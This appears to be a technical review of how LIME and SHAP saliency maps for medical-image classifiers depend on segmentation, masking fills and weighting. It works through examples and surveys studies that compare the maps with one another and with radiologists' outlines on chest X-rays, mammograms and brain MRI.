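Partition SHAP draws no random masks, so repeated runs with the same settings should give the same map, apart from the occasional tie over which rectangle to divide next. The main source of variation is therefore the fill that replaces hidden parts of the image, which the user has to choose. The documentation for SHAP's image masker lists a fixed value, a blur of any size and two kinds of inpainting, which fills the hidden area based on its surroundings.

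Newer methods replace the rectangles. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that straight cuts and SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, both break consistency properties that a hierarchy of regions should have. It proposes a segmentation that preserves them. ShapBPT's *Theory and intuition* describes building the hierarchy from the bottom up by merging neighbouring areas according to the image's content.

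### Scattered and blank maps of brain tumours

In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of SHAP on brain MRI. Their ResNet-50-based classifier labelled slices from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas (slow-growing brain tumours) as showing a tumour or not. They used Owen values to explain the 1,252 slices on which it correctly found a tumour, filling masked areas with a 64 × 64 blur and using up to 2,000 masked images per slice.

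Blake and colleagues turned each SHAP map into a highlight by keeping the highest-scoring pixels, adding more until the classifier detected a tumour from those pixels alone. The highlights had an average of 12 separate areas (standard deviation 13). These usually included the tumour, but others were far from it, and a clinician would have to check each one. The researchers note that the size of the smallest pixel group limits how finely SHAP can trace anything. The conversion from map to highlight may also have broken up the areas. Grad-CAM maps converted the same way averaged about nine areas, although RISE maps averaged fewer than three.

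For some slices, SHAP returned zero everywhere. Blake and colleagues report that masking these slices never changed the classification. Shapley and Owen values add up to the difference between the outputs for the full scan and the fully hidden scan, so a map of zeros is correct when no mask changes the output. It does not mean that the classifier used nothing in the image. Tumours are brighter than the surrounding tissue on these scans, and a blur spreads that brightness without removing it, so the classifier may still have responded to it.

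Two other details fit this explanation. Changing the size of the blur changed the maps and could make them blank, and no single size worked best. The classifier still reported a tumour in 77% of the masked images that RISE produced. SHAP may also have received only the classifier's yes-or-no answer, in which case a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.60 would have counted as no change.

### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

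The other two versions need access to the inside of the network, and they score pixels without hiding any regions. DeepSHAP compares the scan with a reference image and works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to find how much each pixel contributed to the difference in output. It repeats this for many reference images and averages the results. DeepSHAP treats each layer as if it were linear. Chen and colleagues therefore class it as free of variance but not of bias, meaning that repeated runs with the same reference images produce the same map with the same errors.

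GradientSHAP blends the scan with a randomly chosen reference image in random proportions and measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel of the blend. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

where *x* is the scan, *x*′ the reference image and α a random number between 0 and 1. The fraction is the gradient of the output *f* with respect to pixel *i*. The explainer in SHAP's package averages 200 samples by default and picks new ones on each run unless the user sets a seed. Captum's *GradientShap*, a version for the PyTorch software library, can also add random noise to the scan. The maps tend to look like speckle rather than patches.

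The choice of reference images can matter more than the randomness. Sarpong and Commey give an example in which a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Against a reference of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. Against (1, 0), the second gets all of it, because the first doesn't differ from the reference. Both results are correct, but for different comparisons. For a scan, healthy references show what sets the patient apart from healthy people, while references from other patients with pneumonia show what sets the patient apart from those patients.

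The same rule can hide a shortcut. Suppose a hospital explains its X-rays using others from its own collection as references, and all of them have an identical marker in the same corner. At the marker's pixels, *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP both multiply by that difference, so they give the marker exactly zero attribution, however heavily the classifier relies on it.

The number of references matters less. The documentation for SHAP's Deep explainer recommends 100 for a good estimate of the average output and 1,000 for a very good one. If the classifier's outputs on the reference scans have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is 0.03 with 100 references and about 0.01 with 1,000. (The documentation says that the variance falls with the square root of the number, but that is the rate for the standard error.)

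### When a paper only says "SHAP"

A SHAP map in a medical paper may come from any of these four versions. A reader can sometimes tell which from the picture, since rectangles suggest Partition SHAP and speckle suggests one of the gradient-based versions. The fill and the reference images are harder to guess. Blake and colleagues gave enough detail to identify theirs by mentioning Owen values and the size of the blur. Salih and colleagues, who compared SHAP results across four classifiers of tabular heart-attack data, said only that they had used "the codes of SHAP on GitHub". That repository contains all the explainers described here except Captum's.

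Sarpong and Commey argue that users rarely see the choices behind an attribution, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Naming the version of SHAP is not always enough to identify how the image was divided into regions. DIANNA's KernelSHAP uses SLIC. DEEL's *Kernel Shap* uses quickshift if the image array has a separate axis for colour channels and Felzenszwalb if it does not. A grey X-ray can be stored either way, so two people who run the same software on the same X-ray with default settings may start from different regions.

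## Why LIME and SHAP disagree about the same scan

LIME and SHAP can produce different maps of the same prediction even without sampling error. They may divide the scan into different regions, fill hidden regions differently, or weight the same masks differently. With default settings, they usually do all three. For example, LIME's package makes superpixels with quickshift and fills each hidden one with its average colour, while SHAP's package cuts the image into rectangles and leaves the fill to the user.

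### Which pixels share a region

Garreau and Mardaoui explain that quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It estimates the density of points around each one, then links every pixel to the nearest point in a denser spot. Pixels that stay linked form a superpixel.

The result depends largely on quickshift's kernel size, which is the width of the area that counts towards a pixel's density, and its maximum distance, which is the longest link it keeps. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists LIME's defaults as a kernel size of 4 and a maximum distance of 200, and reports that a larger kernel size produces fewer regions.

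Suppose a small nodule lies beside a rib of similar brightness. With a small kernel, quickshift finds a dense centre in the nodule and links the nodule's pixels to it. It then links that centre to the nearest denser point, which may be in the rib. If this link is longer than the maximum distance, quickshift cuts it and the nodule becomes a separate superpixel. Otherwise, the nodule and rib become one superpixel. A large kernel can smooth away the nodule's centre, so the two merge even if the maximum distance is fairly short.

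If a superpixel merges the nodule with a rib, LIME can only hide them together and give them a single score. If the nodule covers 100 pixels and the merged region 1,000, even a map that highlights the right superpixel has an IoU of only 0.1 with the nodule's outline. SHAP's rectangles might group the same nodule with a piece of healthy lung. Both methods would then be responding to the nodule, but LIME's map would also highlight the rib, while SHAP's would include the healthy lung.

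The kernel size is set in pixels, so its effect depends on the resolution of the scan. A nodule 40 pixels wide on a 1,024-pixel X-ray is only about 9 pixels wide once the image is shrunk to 224 pixels for the classifier. The same settings may separate the nodule from its surroundings in one version but not in the other.

Medical images are also harder to divide than most photographs. *LIMEcraft* found that LIME works better when the boundaries between superpixels are sharp, but many lesions fade into the surrounding tissue. It also describes LIME as unsafe for images in which one object partly covers another. The problem is worse on X-rays. Where a rib crosses a nodule, each pixel records both, so no segmentation can put them in different regions.

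### Experiments that change only the segmentation

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2024), in *Evaluating the quality of visual explanations on chest X-ray images*, measured how segmentation affects LIME. They trained a classifier on CheXpert and explained its predictions for 2,000 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a collection where radiologists have drawn boxes around abnormalities. They used 3,000 masks per explanation and compared quickshift with two other segmentation algorithms, SLIC and Felzenszwalb.

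Changing the segmentation settings could greatly alter the explanation of a single X-ray. In one case, three settings produced highlights with IoUs of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.09 against the radiologists' boxes. In another, all three highlights contained the whole annotated area but were about 4, 7 and 14 times its size. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar picked these cases to illustrate their measures, so the cases don't show how often differences this large occur.

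The averages use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the highlight and the boxes as two probability distributions over the pixels. Lower values mean a closer match. The table gives the results for the classifier's top prediction, averaged over maps that highlight one, two and four superpixels.

| Segmentation | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 0.576 | 0.558 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.565 | 0.559 |
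| Quickshift | 0.619 | 0.607 |

Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation method, matched the radiologists least, and tuning did not close the gap. Tuned SLIC smoothed the image heavily and then cut it into about 50 nearly square regions, so following fine edges does not seem to have helped. The experiment does not isolate the effect of kernel size or maximum distance, because tuning quickshift also changed the colour weight and the amount of smoothing.

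Small differences in this table may not mean much. The divergence should be the same for any two regions that do not overlap, but the paper reports 0.693, 0.734 and 0.806 for three highlights that miss the boxes completely. The comparison also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result with biological images. The areas that LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the segmentation method, and quickshift again matched human markings least. Compact-Watershed, which the chest X-ray study did not test, matched them best.

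The size of the regions matters as well as their shape. Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, applied LIME to microscope images of lymph nodes, each 96 pixels square. Besides superpixels, they tried square grids with between 9 and 576 cells. With 576 cells, each only 4 × 4 pixels, the map was almost blank. They concluded that such small cells hold no relevant visual information. Another probable cause is that hiding one tiny piece of a tumour changes little when the rest is visible or mostly hidden already. Sampling error does not explain the blank map, since they used 10,000 masks and repeated runs typically differed by no more than about 0.001.

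Segmentation can also conceal a shortcut. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, studied a classifier of scanned documents that partly relied on printed identification codes. LIME often obscured this reliance when it used quickshift or SLIC, but revealed it when each block of text was its own region. A hospital's marker on an X-ray is also small printed text, so LIME may also miss it if its superpixel includes some background or only part of a letter. The study did not test this on medical images.

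### What the fill leaves behind or adds

Hiding a region should remove the information in it and add nothing. No simple fill reliably does both.

Black is a risky fill for radiographs because air looks black on them. A black patch at the edge of a lung may resemble a pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung), and one inside the lung may resemble a cavity. Suppose a classifier gives a healthy scan a 0.10 probability of pneumothorax, and blacking out some normal tissue raises this to 0.40. The tissue would get a negative score, as if it were evidence against pneumothorax, when the probability rose because the fill created a false sign of the disease. This argument is based on how radiographs look, not on experimental results.

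LIME's default fill replaces the pixels in each segment with their average, which may barely change them because Quickshift groups pixels of similar brightness. If a patch of pneumonia has an average brightness of 180 on a scale of 0 to 255 and its pixels typically differ from that by 5, the default fill changes them by about 5, while a black fill changes them by about 180. The default fill removes the patch's texture but keeps its average brightness, so a classifier that relies on brightness may respond as if the patch were still visible.

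A blur removes details smaller than its width but preserves larger bright areas, probably including the brain tumours in Blake and colleagues' experiment. The same blur could erase a small nodule and leave a large tumour recognisable. The explanation might then assign importance to the nodule but not the tumour, even if the classifier relied on both.

*Inpainting Insights* compared eight simple fills for hidden superpixels in LIME, including black, the superpixel's own average colour and several averages of the surrounding colours. On a photograph of a sticking plaster, none of them led LIME to rank the plaster as the most important superpixel. According to the paper, simple fills fail because the fill may be too similar to what it replaces, or because the outline of the hidden superpixel may reveal its contents. For instance, a round grey patch in a lung still has the shape of a nodule.

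The researchers also tried generated fills, in which a second neural network paints a plausible background. With fills from one such network, LaMa, the explanation did identify the plaster. But a generated fill can restore what it is meant to remove. When a superpixel covered some rose hips but left a thin rim of them visible, LaMa used the rim to paint them back in. Extending the hidden area by 8 pixels solved this and sharply reduced the classifier's confidence. On a scan, the visible rim of a tumour could similarly lead the network to redraw it. LaMa would also have no specific training in anatomy, because it was trained on scenes and faces.

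### Why masked scans are unfamiliar to the classifier

Training adjusts a classifier's outputs on complete scans. It does little to constrain the output for an X-ray masked with 30 flat, sharp-edged grey patches, because no training image looks like that. Two classifiers could give the same answers on every real scan but different answers on masked ones, so their LIME and SHAP maps would differ too.

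*Inpainting Insights* used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how unusual masked photographs are. This distance compares a neural network's late-layer activity on two sets of images, and is lower when the sets are more alike. The researchers compared 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 masked versions of them. The distance was 30.5 for LIME's default flat-colour fill and 6.7 for LaMa. It was 56.5 for DeepFill, an older generative network, so a generated fill can be less realistic than a flat colour. The comparison used everyday photographs, so it does not show how realistic any of the fills would look on a scan.

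Patel notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) that Slack and colleagues exploited this gap in 2020 to make a biased model's LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

### Different weights for the same masks

Even with identical regions and fills, LIME and KernelSHAP can rank the regions differently. Both fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs on masked images, but they give those images different weights.

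In this example, the X-ray has two opacities, A and B, and a side marker, C. The classifier outputs 0.7 if at least one opacity is visible, plus 0.3 if the marker is visible. A simplified LIME kernel multiplies a mask's weight by 0.1 for each region the mask hides.

| Regions hidden | Weight in simplified LIME | Weight in KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1/3 |
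| 3 | 0.001 | Infinite |

Each LIME weight is a product of one factor per region, 1 if the region is visible and 0.1 if it is hidden. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities, with each region independently visible with probability 10/11 and hidden with probability 1/11. Because the regions are independent, a region's coefficient from an unpenalised fit is the average output when the region is visible minus the average when it is hidden.

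When A is visible, the opacities contribute 0.7. When A is hidden, they contribute 0.7 only if B is visible, which gives an average of 0.7 × 10/11, or about 0.636. A's coefficient is the difference:

0.7 − 0.7 × 10/11 = 0.7/11 ≈ 0.064

B's coefficient is the same by symmetry. The marker always adds 0.3, so its coefficient is 0.30.

LIME therefore ranks the marker first by a wide margin. SHAP ranks it last, with Shapley values of 0.35 for each opacity and 0.30 for the marker. Neither result has sampling error, because both calculations use all eight masks.

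The methods disagree because either opacity can support the prediction without the other. LIME gives most weight to images in which little is hidden. If one opacity is hidden in such an image, the other is usually visible and still supports the prediction, so each seems almost unnecessary. KernelSHAP must also match the output for the fully hidden scan, so its three values must add up to 1.0. The opacities account for 0.7 of this, split equally between them. LIME's coefficients add up to only about 0.43, and most of the rest goes into the intercept.

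### When the default settings agree

This reversal happens only if lightly masked images get much more weight than heavily masked ones. With LIME's default kernel and only three regions, each opacity would get about 0.16 and the marker about 0.29 (ignoring the small penalty), so the marker would still rank first.

The result changes if the scan also has 57 irrelevant superpixels. Nearly all random masks now hide about half of the 60 regions, and the default kernel gives these masks nearly equal weight, so B is hidden in almost half of the weighted sample. Each opacity gets about 0.34 and the marker 0.30, the same ranking as in SHAP.

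But LIME and SHAP can still disagree at these settings if a finding spans more regions. Suppose a classifier adds 0.8 to its output only when four patches of a hazy opacity are all visible, and adds 0.15 when a marker is visible. Each patch has a Shapley value of 0.8/4 = 0.20, so the marker ranks last. With LIME's default kernel and 60 regions, the other three patches are all visible in only about 14% of the weighted sample, so each patch gets about 0.11 and the marker ranks first.

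### Two approximations of one classifier

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) give a general account of such disagreements in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showing that eight explanation methods all approximate the model with a simpler one around the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they consider and how they measure the error. LIME and KernelSHAP use the same kind of masks and the same squared error, and differ only in how they weight the masks. Their account does not cover Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT, the method DeepSHAP builds on.

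They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a simple model fits one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its largest error is at least *d*. Here *d* is the smallest worst-case error that any model of that simple type can achieve across all inputs. If the classifier is itself of that type, *d* is zero and one explanation can match it on every input.

The three-region X-ray illustrates the theorem. The table compares the classifier's outputs with the predictions of the two linear models.

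| Image | Classifier | LIME's linear model | SHAP's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| A hidden | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| C hidden | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| A and B hidden | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Everything hidden | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |

LIME's model is much more accurate when one opacity is hidden, and SHAP's is more accurate when both are. No linear model can be accurate on every mask, because a linear model can't represent two regions that substitute for each other. Even the best possible one is wrong by 0.175 on at least one mask.

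Han and colleagues tested their account on tables of health and credit data, where LIME and KernelSHAP gave similar explanations. Both did well when the researchers tested explanations by setting features to zero, but two gradient-based methods, Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad, did better when the test added random noise. The choice of test can therefore decide which method scores best. On scans, a test that replaces regions with grey will probably favour a method that also used grey.

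### What SHAP values cannot guarantee

A SHAP value does not necessarily show how the output would respond to a small change in the scan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a set of reference scans. It is linear if each feature gets the score it would get on its own whenever the model just adds up separate effects of its features. The theorem covers SHAP, which has both properties, but not LIME.

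One of their examples is whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray. Suppose the classifier's output depends only on the watermark's brightness, and stays at 0.6 when the brightness on this patient's scan changes slightly. If the average output on the reference scans is also 0.6, the watermark's SHAP value is 0. If the average is 0.1, the value is 0.5. The classifier behaves the same way near this patient's scan in both cases. The watermark's SHAP value can also be 0 when the classifier responds strongly to small changes in the watermark, if the output on the patient's scan equals the average.

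The proof generalises this example. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the scan and any chosen SHAP value, by changing how the model behaves farther away. The proof requires only that the type of model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. So no rule for reading SHAP values can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. A rule that flags every watermark-sensitive model with a probability of at least 80% will also flag some insensitive models with a probability of at least 80%.

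This is a worst-case result, and a classifier trained on real scans may not behave like the constructed models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. On image data, SHAP, LIME and three gradient-based methods were all close to random guessing at identifying which pixels affected the output. That test changed single pixels by a limited amount, so it does not directly measure how well a map predicts the effect of hiding a whole superpixel. The theorem does not answer that question either, because it assumes the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes being studied.

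*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a linear attribution can fail even for a simple model with only one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups instead of single features. In the three-region example, a group containing both opacities would get the full 0.7, which neither LIME nor SHAP shows when it scores the opacities separately.

### How often practitioners see disagreement

Krishna and colleagues combined interviews, experiments and a survey. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 (84%) had often met conflicting explanations. They had many chances to see disagreement, because 22 of the 25 almost always used several methods on the same prediction. The 84% is not the share of predictions on which methods disagree, and it does not measure disagreement on medical scans.

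Based on the interviews, the researchers defined six measures. Four measure the share of top features that two explanations have in common. One of these counts every shared feature, and the other three count only those with the same rank, the same sign, or both. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one using a rank correlation and the other using the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order. The researchers then applied six explanation methods to models of tabular data, text and images.

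LIME and KernelSHAP mostly agreed on 1,449 everyday photographs, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. About 95% of their top features were the same, and 82% also had the same rank and sign. Both methods used the same regions, taken from outlines that came with the photographs, so segmentation could not cause disagreement. Such outlines usually separate a few objects from the background, and two methods can agree more easily on how to rank a few large regions than on how to rank 60 superpixels. These conditions favour agreement, so the result does not predict how closely the methods will agree on a scan when one uses quickshift and the other uses rectangles.

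In the survey, 25 people from universities and companies compared conflicting explanations of a model that predicts whether the COMPAS algorithm rates a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. When they chose between two methods, they often cited the theory behind one or said its explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen had encountered disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper counts the first two groups together when it reports that 86% relied on arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do.

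### Can disagreement be informative?

One view is that LIME and SHAP measure different things, so a conflict between them is informative rather than a fault. Han and colleagues' account supports this view. In the three-region example, LIME correctly estimates what happens when little of the scan is missing, while SHAP correctly divides the whole output among the regions.

Comparing a region's LIME and SHAP scores can show how the classifier combines regions. A's score is 0.064 in simplified LIME and 0.35 in SHAP because B can replace it. If the classifier needed both opacities to output 0.7, A's Shapley value would still be 0.35, but its LIME coefficient would be 0.7 × 10/11, or about 0.64. With these weights, a LIME score far below the Shapley value suggests that the regions can replace each other, and one far above it suggests that the classifier needs both.

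This works only if everything except the weights is the same. Different superpixels, fills or reference scans could produce the same gap, regardless of how the regions interact. LIME's default kernel also makes the two cases nearly indistinguishable on a scan with 60 regions, where A would get about 0.34 if the classifier needed either opacity and about 0.36 if it needed both. A radiologist comparing the two maps usually could not tell which cause explains the difference.

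*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation of a single prediction reveals nothing definite about a model unless one also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar inputs. If this is right, a second map of the same kind does not supply that information, whether or not it agrees with the first.

The argument that disagreement is informative therefore holds for controlled comparisons but is weak for two maps made with default settings. For a specific question, running the classifier directly is often better. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform more complex attribution methods for such questions. On the three-region scan, the output stays at 1.0 when either opacity is hidden alone and falls to 0.3 when both are hidden. These three masked images are enough to show that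 either opacity can substitute for the other, provided that the fill really hides them.

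## Comparisons of the maps with each other and with radiologists' markings

LIME and SHAP tend to highlight different parts of a chest X-ray or mammogram, and neither matches radiologists' markings closely. Both did much better in one study of brain MRI. The scores also depend on the size of the finding, the cut-off and the classifier, so rankings often change between studies.

### Agreement on chest X-rays

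Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on test X-rays from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They trained two classifiers on NIH X-rays. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits the image into square patches and learns how they relate. For up to 500 X-rays per source, they ran all three methods on the findings that the classifier flagged. LIME used 1,000 masks. SHAP used expected gradients, the calculation behind GradientSHAP, with 50 reference X-rays.

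They reduced each map to one number, which they call anatomical enrichment. This is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers 60% of the image and holds 90% of the positive attribution, the enrichment is 1.5. If the positive attribution is spread evenly over the image, the enrichment is 1.

Two methods agree on this measure if they rank the same flags as strongly or weakly concentrated on the chest. Which methods agree depends on the classifier. For DenseNet-121, SHAP agreed well with Grad-CAM (rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79 across hospitals), while LIME agreed only weakly with either (0.06 to 0.45). For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed with each other (0.51 to 0.62), while Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with either (0.08 to 0.22).

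Even the higher correlations don't show that two maps highlight the same tissue, because both maps can have an enrichment of 1.5 even if LIME marks the left lung and SHAP marks the right.

In a 2025 study, Rafferty and colleagues compared the pixels highlighted by LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on a test set of about 3,600 chest X-rays. The maps consistently had few of their top pixels in common. The classifier was only moderately good. The paper gives its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1, as 0.74 in the text and 0.631 in a table.

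### Shared pixels on mammograms

Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan ran LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE on 56 mammograms and reported exact overlaps in their 2022 paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*. Their classifier, a small convolutional network, labelled each tumour benign or malignant. It was right on 54 of the 56 test images (96%) and on 49 of another 56 used to choose settings (87.5%).

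LIME's highlight consisted of its six highest-scoring superpixels. The researchers counted its pixels and took the same number of top pixels from each of the other two maps.

| Maps compared | Average share of pixels in common | Range over the 56 images |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and RISE | 28.3% | 7.7% to 52.2% |
| LIME and SHAP | 24.7% | 8.7% to 48.2% |
| RISE and SHAP | 22.5% | 0% to 45.0% |
| All three | 9.5% | 0% to 25.9% |

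Rafferty and colleagues call this agreement startlingly low. But the overlap expected by chance depends on how large an area the maps mark, which the paper doesn't report.

| Share of the image that each map marks | Expected overlap of two random maps | Expected overlap of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

If the LIME and SHAP maps each cover a quarter of the mammogram, they overlap no more than chance would predict. If each covers 5%, they overlap about five times as much as chance would predict, although three quarters of each map's pixels still lie outside the other map. The second case seems closer to the truth, because the researchers chose quickshift settings that produce many small superpixels.

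The black background around the breast complicates the comparison. Suppose the breast fills 60% of the image, and each map marks 15% of the image but never the background. If the marked pixels were scattered at random within the breast, the two maps would share about 25% (15/60) of them. An overlap like the one between LIME and SHAP could therefore arise just because both maps avoid the background.

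Rafferty and colleagues tried three to seven superpixels and chose six because the average agreement among all three methods first fell at seven, so the choice, if anything, favours agreement.

Which methods look most alike depends on the measure. LIME and SHAP agreed most on Kendall's tau over all pixels, at 0.154, while the other two pairs were close to zero. Rafferty and colleagues think the most likely reason is that LIME and SHAP both give one score to a whole superpixel. RISE shares more top pixels with LIME than SHAP does, but RISE and LIME rank the full set of pixels quite differently.

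### Overlap with radiologists' outlines

*SHAMSUL* is the fullest comparison of LIME and SHAP with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays. Alam and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on 223,414 CheXpert images and tested it on 234 X-rays from 200 patients. The outlines came from CheXlocalize, a public set of radiologists' markings of ten findings on CheXpert images. The researchers ran LIME and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples each and otherwise standard settings. They also ran Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network and divides the output among the pixels.

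Otsu's method turned each map into a highlight for computing IoU by picking the cut-off that best separates high scores from low ones. The table gives each method's average for the finding on which it did best.

| Method | Highest mean IoU | Findings with a mean of zero or no usable values |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.225 (edema, fluid in the lungs) | Lung lesion |
| SHAP | 0.301 (pneumothorax) | Lung lesion, consolidation, enlarged cardiomediastinum |
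| Grad-CAM | 0.234 (cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart) | Lung lesion |
| LRP | 0.178 (enlarged cardiomediastinum) | Lung lesion |

Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, and an enlarged cardiomediastinum is a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest. The zeros for lung lesions are weak evidence because only one test X-ray showed a lesion.

SHAP's 0.301 is the highest average in the study, but only eight test X-rays showed a pneumothorax. It also looks much worse on the study's other measure, the hit rate, which is the share of maps whose highest-scoring point lies inside the radiologist's outline. The next table shows the hit rates beside the classifier's AUROC for each finding.

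| Finding | Positive X-rays | AUROC | LIME | SHAP | Grad-CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 126 | 0.87 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.024 | 0.346 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 109 | 0.60 | 0.092 | 0 | 0.164 | 0.137 |
| Support devices | 107 | 0.89 | 0.271 | 0.094 | 0.037 | 0.381 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 80 | 0.53 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.315 |
| Cardiomegaly | 68 | 0.80 | 0.311 | 0.193 | 0.176 | 0.706 |
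| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 67 | 0.91 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0.373 |
| Edema | 45 | 0.87 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Consolidation | 33 | 0.51 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax | 8 | 0.68 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 | 0.124 |
| Lung lesion | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For pneumothorax, SHAP has the best IoU in the study but a hit rate of zero. This can happen if the highlighted area covers part of the radiologist's outline but its highest-scoring pixel lies outside it. The hit rate is also a poor measure for superpixel maps, because every pixel in the top superpixel has the same score and the result depends on how the program breaks ties. A program that takes the first of the tied pixels will pick one on the superpixel's upper edge, which may lie outside the outline even if most of the superpixel is inside it.

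The classifier was weak, with a weighted average AUROC of 0.76. For pneumonia, which has no outlines in CheXlocalize, the AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing, and for consolidation and atelectasis it was barely higher. A classifier that can hardly detect consolidation may not be using the consolidated tissue, so there is no reason to expect its maps to highlight that tissue. Poor detection doesn't explain every failure, though. The AUROC for pleural effusion was 0.91, yet LIME's highest point fell inside the outline on only about one of the 67 X-rays, and SHAP's never did.

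The low hit rates seem partly peculiar to *SHAMSUL*. Chapagai and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 and compared its maps with CheXlocalize outlines for seven of the same findings. The map's highest point fell inside the outline in 54% of 827 cases. In *SHAMSUL*, the average hit rate for those seven findings, weighted by the number of positive X-rays, was about 9%. The network design and explanation method were the same, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in training, image processing or software. These differences may also have lowered the LIME and SHAP scores in *SHAMSUL*.

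### One X-ray with two findings

Alam and colleagues examined one X-ray that the classifier labeled as showing both lung opacity (probability 0.58) and support devices such as tubes or pacemakers (probability 0.92).

| Method | IoU for lung opacity | IoU for support devices |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| SHAP | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM | No score | 0.06 |
| LRP | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Radiologists outlined three areas of opacity. LIME and SHAP each covered parts of two of them. LIME also marked the left shoulder and an artefact on top of it, while SHAP also marked the left shoulder, the arm, the neck and an artefact. Grad-CAM marked nothing relevant. For support devices, LIME highlighted much of the left side of the body, and SHAP highlighted everything except the middle of the image.

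LRP's scores provide a baseline for the other methods because, according to Alam and colleagues, its highlights cover the entire image. The IoU of such a highlight equals the share of the image inside the outline, so the outlined opacities fill roughly 12% of this X-ray and the devices roughly 4%. For opacity, LIME's 0.31 is well above the baseline of roughly 0.12, and SHAP's 0.17 is only a little above it. For support devices, SHAP's 0.03 is slightly below the baseline of roughly 0.04.

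The classifier gave its highest probability of lung opacity, 0.63, to another X-ray. On this image, LRP had an IoU of 0.24, SHAP and Grad-CAM 0.23, and LIME 0.16. A map that highlighted the whole image would have scored higher than all four. SHAP scored higher than LIME even though it highlighted almost the entire image, which would be almost useless to a radiologist, while LIME marked part of one of the three outlined areas.

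Alam and colleagues noticed this conflict. They concluded that Grad-CAM had the most balanced IoU scores across the findings, but that LIME's maps looked the most medically meaningful. The judgement about LIME was their own, since no clinician reviewed the maps.

### How closely radiologists match each other

Radiologists also outline the same finding differently, so an IoU of 1 is not a realistic target. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, created CheXlocalize partly to measure this disagreement. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of three outlined the same findings. The researchers then scored the second group's outlines and the heatmaps against the reference.

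"Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation" tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and Occlusion. It did not test LIME or SHAP, although other papers often cite it as evidence about heatmaps in general. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 did best overall, but its mean IoU was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' (24.0% in the published article, 26.6% in the preprint), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

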